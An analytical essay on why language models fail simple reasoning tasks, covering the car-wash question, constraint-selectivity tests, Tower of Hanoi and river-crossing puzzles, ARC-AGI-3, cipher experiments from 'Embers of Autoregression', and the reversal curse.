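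In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin posted a question asking whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if he wants to wash his car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that he had tried the question on four chat assistants, and all four said to walk. The question is not quite a logic task as written, because it omits the deciding premise that the car has to be at the car wash.

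Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, an informal test by a company that sells access to models, made each model choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose "drive", the right answer. On ten further tries, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. A survey firm put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven models scored above 71.5% in Wunderlich's results, so people did better than 46 of the 53 models, not 48 as he writes. One of the 46 is GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. That score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%, so ten tries are too few to tell whether GPT-5 does better or worse than people.

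The 28.5% of people who answered "walk" are the best argument that the question is ambiguous. People seldom ask whether to drive when driving is the only option, so a cooperative listener may look for a situation in which walking makes sense, such as the car already being there or the speaker only wanting to book a slot. But they may equally have overlooked the car, since they were choosing between two buttons and had no reason to think for long.

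The models' stated reasons fit an oversight better than a different reading of the question. Models that answered "walk" wrote about the short distance, the fuel and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an automatic wash would require the car, but still chose "walk". Some correct answers had equally poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar picked "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, and then used the same reasoning to pick "walk" ten times out of ten.

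A correct "drive" is therefore weak evidence too, since a model may say it without having registered that the car must come along. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether the answer changes when the constraint or the distance does. For seven openly available models they computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the constraint settled the matter, s would be negative at every distance to the car wash. Instead it fell with distance in all seven models, along nearly the same S-shaped curve as for coffee (the correlations were 0.80 to 0.97), only lower by a roughly constant amount:

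s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ, with δ between −2.0 and −10.1.

The need for the car is therefore one more consideration added to distance. In six of the models, it was too weak to change the answer at short range, and they switched to "drive" only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" at every distance. But it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. A tester who asked only the original question would have credited it with noticing the constraint.

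These curves also bear on the ambiguity. A model that treated the question as an errand without the car should produce the same curve as it does for the coffee shop, and no model did. However, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model could write any reasoning. In Wunderlich's test, which also required a reason, GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten tries.

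Their larger experiment, CORE-100, deals with ambiguity more directly. It has 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a minimal edit. A couch is too heavy to carry, for instance, and changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem and reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged each version, and a scenario survived only if at least four of them agreed on the answer. The researchers fixed the scenarios before testing any model on them. They then measured selectivity,

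S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model takes the option that the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p(R) is how often it takes the same option after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that always plays safe by driving has p(A) = 1 and S = 0.

| | Constraint applies, p(A) | Constraint removed, p(R) | Selectivity, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
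| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, on which Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score. The model falls to fourth of ten when the versions with the constraint removed are also counted, because it often acts on constraints that aren't there. The human row somewhat overstates human performance, since the same people's ratings decided which scenarios to keep.

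The models also missed real constraints, mostly the requirement that something, such as the car, be present at the destination. On scenarios with this type of constraint, they chose correctly in 73% of samples on average, compared with 92–100% for other types. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to their car, the models chose to drive 46% of the time on average. Ambiguity may explain some of the "walk" answers to the original question, but it is a poor explanation for errors on scenarios where the raters had to agree.

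### Whether the models know better

Models that fail such questions usually have the relevant knowledge. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a prompt called STAR, which sets out steps for reasoning. With this prompt alone, the model correctly answered "drive" in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be there. When the same steps were part of a long prompt like those used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

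In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis. They tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases. Models that had noticed the problem but carried on could often supply the missing common sense when asked about the premise alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

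Wu and colleagues kept requests on which a strong model had failed, so, as they acknowledge, their scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also count a response as a failure if it points out the impossibility and then does the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases and declined in 27%. If pointing out the impossibility were enough to pass, it would score 71% and overtake Claude Opus 4.7, at 68%. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on the scoring rule, and users may well disagree about which behaviour they want.

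A prompt may produce the right answer by pushing the model towards the cautious option whatever the facts. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models, scoring both members of each pair. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. When they asked GPT-5.4 to first list the conditions for reaching the goal, it got no better where the constraint applied and chose the cautious option more often where it didn't. The STAR experiment had no version of the question in which walking was right. It shows that Sonnet 4.6 can state the constraint, but not whether the model would drop it for someone who only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash.

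### Long puzzles and the collapse in accuracy

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple looked for the limits of reasoning models using four puzzles. The puzzles were fully specified, and the researchers could make them larger without changing the rules.

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
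- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. The written reasoning at first grew longer as the puzzles grew, but it began to shrink near the size where scores collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could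 not reliably carry out exact computation.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test. The most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the researchers had set such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find, while the simulator accepted any valid one.

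The objection to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was that its solutions are too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution, yet most models failed before reaching 9 disks. Lawsen concedes this after correcting an earlier estimate, and suggests that models choose to stop early. In someone else's rerun, one model did stop early, writing that it wanted "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials.

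In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept the main conclusion, and their evidence for it on Tower of Hanoi is good. With 8 disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. A model that was only abbreviating a long answer would leave moves out rather than make a wrong one so early. To check whether unlucky sampling caused the failures, they also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable token. It failed completely at 8 disks, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of those puzzles and collapsed at 9. Performance errors of the kind Stanovich and West describe therefore can't explain the collapse.

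Compounding doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. Even if "almost perfect" means only 95%, about two thirds of its solutions for 8 disks, which take 255 moves, would be correct if errors were independent and equally likely on each move. But hardly any of the 8-disk solutions in its reasoning were correct, so the error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

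Replications support the Tower of Hanoi result but overturn much of the River Crossing result. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeats the Hanoi test with up to 8 disks and reports no truncated answers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and restarting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks. On solvable river crossings, however, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

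That is less impressive than it sounds, because with room for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back without ever leaving an actor without an agent. The solution repeats this pattern for about 200 crossings. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore found no clear link between the length of a solution and its difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues point out in their revision that most models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle of 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that size. Since a comparable model could solve them, the other models' failure is unlikely to reflect a limit of all such networks.

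The dispute over Lawsen's program is about which norm applies. If the intended task is to know how to solve Tower of Hanoi, a model that writes a correct program has done it. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can carry out the steps, and they reply that the program probably appears in the training text, so writing it proves little. The two results are compatible, because a model can know the method and still be unable to follow it reliably for a few hundred moves. The study doesn't establish that this weakness is peculiar to language models, since it had no human comparison group and many people would also lose their place reciting 255 moves without a board.

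All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine puzzles and to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and, as its title indicates, finds that complexity still limits them. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) makes a sharper comparison, using logical circuits instead of puzzles. On deep circuits, two leading models got 1% right by reasoning alone, although no request was cut off early. With a tool for running code, they solved 44 of 50. Newer models therefore still fail at long exact computations, but most of the difficulty disappears when they can use a program to do the computation.

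### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Testers may allow or withhold several aids besides running code. ARC-AGI-3 raises the question of one of them, help with keeping a record of what has happened so far. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark of small, unfamiliar games in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by acting and watching what happens. The benchmark therefore tests rule induction. At least two people solved each of its 135 environments without training.

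The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The foundation attributed the failures to the models' reasoning and described three patterns of error.

Most often, the models noticed what single actions did but didn't combine these observations to understand how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to aim the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones, as when GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for Breakout. They also drew the wrong lesson from success. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game while wrongly believing that a click moved its character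 instantly, then kept clicking on the second level, where this no longer worked.

A model plays such games through a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* defines as the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and tracks the state of the task. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

Managing the record of a long game looks like what Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary demand, so a harness that did it better might raise a model's score without any change to the model. One could object that human players have to remember the game themselves, and that keeping track of observations is part of working out the rules. On that view, a harness that manages the record does some of the reasoning. Either way, anyone reporting a score needs to name the harness.

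Some of the failures in the 160 runs are hard to blame on the harness. Opus 4.7 found both facts about the container within six steps, when there was little to keep track of. But the analysis covers only two models, so it can't establish a fixed limit of language models.

### What a test has to control

Before attributing a failure to the model, a tester needs to know that the question has one right answer and that the scorer accepts it. People can check the answer, as raters did for CORE-100, or a program can search for the solution to a puzzle. The scorer needs a separate test on answers already known to be right. When Li and colleagues told a judge model about each scenario's constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the constraint no longer applied. Without that information, the same judge made no mistakes on the 480 answers it graded.

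The test also needs matched questions whose right answers differ, or a model that answers out of habit will seem to be reasoning. The modus tollens questions lacked this control because the answer was always "Yes", and the original car-wash question lacked it too. Each question has to be run many times, since six of the eleven models that first answered "drive" did not do so consistently. The tester also has to give the model enough room to answer, state which tools and harness it had, and vary both if the claim is about ability. If the model is compared with people, they have to work under similar limits.

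By these standards, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 with a single harness is not enough to show what a model cannot do. Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks is solvable and its solution fits within the output limits, but models still fail at temperature zero, so the failure comes from the models tested, at least when they work without tools. The CORE-100 scenarios about things that must be present meet nearly all the conditions, and current models still get about a quarter of them wrong. *BrainBench* (2026), which found 40% accuracy on similar riddles, attributes such errors to the training text, where a nearby destination is nearly always a reason to walk.

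## Failures traced to next-word prediction and its training text

Explanations like the one in *BrainBench* are easy to give after a model has failed, since one can usually find some habit of the training text that matches the mistake. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked in the opposite direction. They began with the problem that developers train a language model to solve, and predicted from it which questions the model would find hard. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.)

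### The argument and its three predictions

The argument has four premises.

1. The problem a system developed to solve shapes its strengths and weaknesses, even if the system later serves another purpose. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds. Some human back pain is the legacy of a skeleton that evolved for walking on four legs.
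2. A language model's problem is to predict the next word of Internet text with the means available to a neural network.
3. Neural networks learn statistics, so a network with this problem learns how often words and sequences of words occur in Internet text.
4. People then give the model tasks in which those frequencies are irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that how often tasks and pieces of text appear in the training data will affect a model's answers. They predict that models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They also predict that models will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the rules of the task completely determine that answer, and that the likelihood of the question will have a similar but weaker effect. These predictions compare performance and don't imply that a model cannot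 do a task, so a better prompt that raised every score would not refute them.

The second prediction has a mathematical motivation. The running example is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. The input is the coded message and the output is the decoded one. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer. The second measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of text, regardless of the message. Only one candidate fits a rot-13 message, so with exact probabilities the first factor is zero for all the others and the second makes no difference. But a trained network only estimates these probabilities, and its estimates leave the wrong candidates with some probability, so the second factor can affect the answer.

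One of the test messages decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 ended it with "own". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network's estimate of the fit is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.05 for "own", but "own" is 100 times as likely to end such a sentence. "Owl" then scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "own" scores 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the model gives "own" a probability of about 85%. If further training cuts the 0.05 to 0.001, the score for "own" drops to 0.1 and the model gives "owl" 90%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does.

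If coded messages in the training text come with their correct solutions, a perfect learner would write "owl" in this example, so next-word prediction does not favour the wrong answer. The error occurs only if the network has learned the cipher imperfectly, and the frequencies in the text then determine which mistake it makes. Even the best-known argument for blaming the training objective therefore relies partly on a shortcoming of the learner.

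### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They used sentences from a news site as the most likely answers. They made less likely answers by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, then shuffled the result to make the least likely ones. GPT-4 scored as follows with the most and least likely answers.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
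|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Whether a task was common or rare had at least as large an effect. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages when each letter was shifted one place in the alphabet and 76% when the shift was three, but only 2% when it was two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a public collection of web text used as a substitute for GPT-4's undisclosed training text. GPT-4 scored below 3% on every shift except these three. It calculated (9/5)x + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, correctly in 33% of cases, but never got (7/5)x + 31 right.

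Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on sorting in the first and 32% in the second. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on sorting lists of numbers. These lists serve as a control, because if sorting backwards were simply harder, GPT-4's score should have dropped similarly for descending order.

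The evidence for the third prediction was weaker, as expected. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences into rot-13 and 11% of unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

GPT-4's wrong answers also tended toward more probable text, as predicted. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an implausible word with similar spelling, both models decoded the message to the original word more often than to the implausible word actually in it. On rare ciphers, where GPT-4 could decode little of the message, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Tokenization is unlikely to explain these errors, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of single-token words. However, the frequency of each shift does not fully explain GPT-4's accuracy, since it decoded shifts of one and three better than rot-13,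 which is by far the most common shift in the C4 corpus.

### Does the effect survive training for reasoning?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released that year. On rot-13, it scored higher than GPT-4, but its accuracy still rose with the likelihood of the answer, from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

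At first, o1 showed almost no gap between common and rare tasks. It scored 100% on forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on forming them from second letters, a version GPT-4 had almost always got wrong. These scores were too high to reveal a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12, but only when the answers were less likely text. Even on the acronyms, it wrote far more reasoning for the rare version than the common one.

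They suggest two ways the effect could arise. The model may be biased toward likely words as it writes its reasoning, and if it compares several lines of reasoning, it may favor the one with the most plausible answer. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o1 to tell which is right.

Later work on ciphers and copying is similar to these experiments but does not repeat them. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested made many errors on names, which are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence. In one example, a model deciphered a patient's record as garbled passport details with an expiry date. This matches the second prediction, but the benchmark did not compare likely and unlikely answers to the same cipher. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on copying strings of 1,000 letters. Each string repeats a short pattern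 of a's and b's, with some letters flipped at random. Difficulty with copying supports the prediction only if the models' errors tend to restore the pattern.

### When the text favours an invalid conclusion

The cipher errors depend on imperfect learning, unlike the "yes" about the robins when the training text favours it. The loss shows how hard training pushes a model towards such an answer. In an invented case, 70% of the continuations of some context in the training text state an invalid conclusion, and the other 30% state the valid one. If a model gives the invalid conclusion a probability of q, its average loss on this context is

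L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of the loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. A model that applied the logic correctly and gave the invalid conclusion a probability of only 1% would have a loss of 3.23, more than five times as high, and training would raise that probability towards 0.7. Sampling from the model's probabilities would then produce the invalid conclusion 70% of the time, while always picking the most probable continuation would produce it every time, making the model look more consistently illogical than the people who wrote the text.

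Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes the general point. He describes a model as a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution over what comes next. Nothing in the training objective requires κ to respect logic. Højer proposes two measures of how far a model does so anyway. The first applies to changes t that leave the logic of a context intact, such as renaming a variable. The distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should then be no more than a small number ε. The second applies to rules of inference. If y follows from x by some rule, then

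κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

should hold for a small δ. In the invented case the valid conclusion has a probability of only 0.3, so δ is at least 0.7.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes a rough test of renaming. Models had to pick the negation of a logical formula from four options, and the researchers varied only the names in the formula. With the most deeply nested formulas, replacing single letters with random 20-character strings lowered o1's accuracy from 75% to 62% and DeepSeek R1's from 82% to 68%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 82%. Malek and colleagues think that training left the models unfamiliar with random strings. They also saw models abbreviate the strings and copy them wrongly, so some of the loss may be unrelated to the logic.

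Højer concludes that language models do not reason in the usual sense of the word, but his premises don't establish this. A network may have acquired some logical consistency even though its training objective does not enforce it, and his two measures are a way to find out.

### Valid and invalid conclusions from the same circuits

Chan and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce logical-looking conclusions without any logic. It combines two circuits, parts of a network that researchers have linked to particular behaviours.

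The name-selection circuit, which researchers call indirect object identification, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It finds the names in the text, suppresses the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other, "Mary". The induction circuit repeats sequences. If "Harry Potter" has occurred and "Harry" occurs again, the circuit raises the probability of "Potter".

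A model with only these two circuits would correctly complete the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The first circuit would output "Sam" because "Ann" has occurred twice, and the second would add "made dinner" because those words followed "Sam" earlier. The conclusion, "Sam made dinner", is valid by modus ponens. The same steps would also give a valid conclusion if the first premise joined the two clauses with "and" or "if and only if", or if it read "either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner" and the second premise denied that Ann had lunch.

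But suppose the second premise is "Sam made dinner" instead. "Sam" now appears twice, so the model writes "Ann had lunch". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since Sam may have made dinner for some other reason. The circuits did the same thing as before, and whether the conclusion is valid depends only on the premises.

Chan and colleagues then tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 7,600 prompts of each form, valid and invalid, and counted how often each model continued with the conclusion that the two circuits would produce. Most models did so for most prompts of both forms. One exception, the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, often completed the valid prompts this way but seldom the invalid ones. Inspection showed that such exceptions were due to slips, such as changing the tense of a verb or writing that Ann had dinner, and not to any recognition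 of the fallacy.

The results fit the proposed mechanism, but Chan and colleagues examined only the outputs of the 13 models, not their internal circuits. A system that had learned the fallacy from human writing would give the same answers. It is also unclear how a perfect predictor would complete the invalid prompts. People seldom write "Therefore," and then say that no conclusion follows, so the most likely continuation may well be the fallacy. Confirming this would require counting such passages in the training text.

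The experiment also exposes a gap in Højer's second measure. The model with two circuits doesn't follow modus ponens, but this shows only on the invalid prompts. It gives the valid conclusion a high probability in every modus ponens prompt, so its δ for that rule is small, and by this measure it would seem to follow the rule.

Chan and colleagues decline to call a base model's invalid conclusions fallacies, because developers trained the model only to continue text, not to reason validly. The conclusions are still invalid, but the errors may come from that training, so they are poor evidence that the model could not have reasoned correctly.

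### The reversal curse

Changing the training is a stronger way to test whether it causes a failure. Researchers have done this for the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A".

Berglund and colleagues invented 30 facts for each training set, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", and wrote 30 paraphrases of each. They trained the largest GPT-3 model on these paraphrases. When the description came before the name in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions in the same order. When the name came first, the model never produced it from the description, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model's size or family, adding training data, and including examples of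 other facts in both orders made no difference.

They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parents it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity child in only 33% of cases. This result is more tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names occurred in GPT-4's training text.

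Models such as GPT-4 easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, but not when they learned "A is B" in training. The training objective may explain this difference. For a text in which A comes first, the sum that training increases contains log p(B | A) but not log p(A | B), so training does not directly teach the model to produce A after B.

The invented training set has no contexts in which B comes first, so a model can fit it perfectly whether or not it can reverse the facts. This makes the failure a case of underspecification. But D'Amour and colleagues expect identically trained models to differ when the training leaves a question open, and here all the models failed in the same direction. The networks must share a tendency to store facts in one direction, which left-to-right training does not correct.

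Changing the training text removes the failure in some controlled tests. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a copy of every training text with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. In one test with made-up symbols, the training data gave every fact in one order and half of the facts in the other, and the model had to supply the missing half. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. On invented biographies, models trained in the usual way never produced a person's full name from all the other details, while reverse training raised accuracy to 99%. Accuracy stayed at zero when the model was given only a birth date, perhaps because the network stores the name jointly with all the details. The gain was much smaller with real web text. When a model with 1.4 billion parameters had ten tries to name a celebrity from the celebrity's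 parent, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.4%.

Since the network and the loss formula stayed the same, the order of the text must be a cause of the failure. But the reversed copies supply the missing direction, so they do not show that the model has learned to infer it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) comes closer to showing such inference. It adds a different kind of training example, the identity bridge, without reversing any text or changing the training method. A model with a billion parameters then answered half of the reversal questions. The remaining failures come from a learned shortcut that proved hard to remove.

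Other researchers changed the training objective. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. Because the two models differ in other ways too, it is more informative that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's own accuracy by about 70 points. The reversal curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words from the text on both sides. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out to explain why. Developers can therefore reduce the reversal curse by changing either the text or the objective, so it is not a fixed limit of neural networks.

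### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues varied the question instead of the training, making small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each became trivial. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, but proving it takes some ingenuity. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

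All ten models in this test did worse on the trivial versions, by margins ranging from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many solutions contained leftovers from the famous puzzle, including 38 of o1's 97. Of those 38, 22 were wrong answers that followed the original solution almost exactly. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it argued that the usual proof of impossibility no longer worked, which does not prove that the chameleons can do it.

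To test whether the models could solve the easy problems at all, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them in new settings. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
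| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

Every model improved in the new setting, so resemblance to the famous puzzle was part of the problem, though how much varied by model. The new setting removed the whole deficit for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but for o1 it recovered only 9 of 27 points, or about six puzzles. Either the new setting still resembled the original too closely or o1 had some other difficulty with these questions. On this smaller set, o3 did not do worse on the trivial versions.

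The errors could also reflect a reasonable guess that the prompt contains a misprint. Someone who recognises a famous puzzle with one number changed may suspect a misprint and answer the original. McCoy and colleagues similarly note that restoring the plausible word in their ciphers would be helpful if the sentence contained a typing error. The new settings can't rule this out, because a reader who doesn't recognise a puzzle has no reason to suspect a misprint. A prompt stating that the numbers are correct would test this explanation.

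Failures on the trivial puzzles are similar to the reversal curse in how they arise from the training objective. If a famous puzzle always has the same answer in the training text, both "solve the puzzle" and "give the usual answer" predict that answer perfectly. The two rules give different answers on the edited version, but that version is too rare in the text to have determined which rule the model learned.

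### Three objections

A common reply is that a perfect predictor of text would often have to reason. The objective does reward the ability to reason, since a system that can follow a proof is better at predicting its last line. But the system must also work out from the context when a mistake is coming. It may need to know the right answer in order to supply the wrong one in a textbook passage of the kind Chan and colleagues describe. Next-word prediction can thus produce a model that has the ability to reason but does not use it, which a test that records only the answer would count as inability.

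Another objection is that a training objective does not determine how a network meets it. McCoy and colleagues accept this. Their analysis is at what the psychologist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and not the steps it takes to solve it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses their work as an example of this approach. Their cipher results show how much the approach leaves out. A network that had learned to move letters back by any number of places would have decoded shifts of one, two and three equally well, and would have had a slightly lower loss, since text with a shift of two does occur. GPT-4 had learned some shifts and not others. We can infer from each cipher's frequency which shifts it had practice with, but to explain why that practice did not carry over to other shifts, we need to know how such networks learn.

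The third objection is that post-training changes the objective, so arguments about next-word prediction may not apply to the models people use. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues set instruction tuning aside because they conjectured that the much longer pre-training stage matters more. Chan and colleagues are more cautious and compare a base model to a classifier trained to recognise tumours. If that classifier is bad at guessing patients' sex from the same images, this is little evidence of how well a classifier trained to identify sex would perform. Similarly, the fallacies of base models need not persist after post-training.

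The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes the effect. GPT-4 failed on the unlikely sentences even after post-training, so the effect can persist, and in o1 it persisted after training for reasoning as well. But o1 performed much better on rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues regard both results as consistent with their approach, because training for reasoning should help and earlier next-word prediction should leave traces. This makes the approach hard to refute. Unless it specifies how much each stage of training contributes, it is compatible with almost any score for o1, as long as o1 is not more accurate when the correct answer is unlikely.

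### Which failures the argument predicted

Models' dependence on common tasks, likely answers and likely questions is the finding that most deserves to be called a prediction. McCoy and colleagues published their predictions together with the results, so there is no independent record that the predictions came first. However, their argument also required several details that would have been easy to get wrong, such as that models would show no gap when sorting numbers, and which words would replace the right ones. Chan and colleagues also specified the exact conclusion they expected for each prompt, but they derived it from circuits that other researchers had already discovered, not from the training objective alone.

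*Embers of Autoregression* lists eight further effects, including social biases, sensitivity to wording, memorised oddities, sensitivity to tokens and trouble combining familiar parts in new ways. The paper draws on earlier studies for most of these, so its argument explains them after the fact. It discusses token sensitivity and the trouble with new combinations under architecture, which it can do because the argument's second premise covers the network's means of solving the problem as well as the objective and the text. Tracing a failure to "the problem the model was trained to solve", in this broad sense, does not separate a specification error from a limit of the network.

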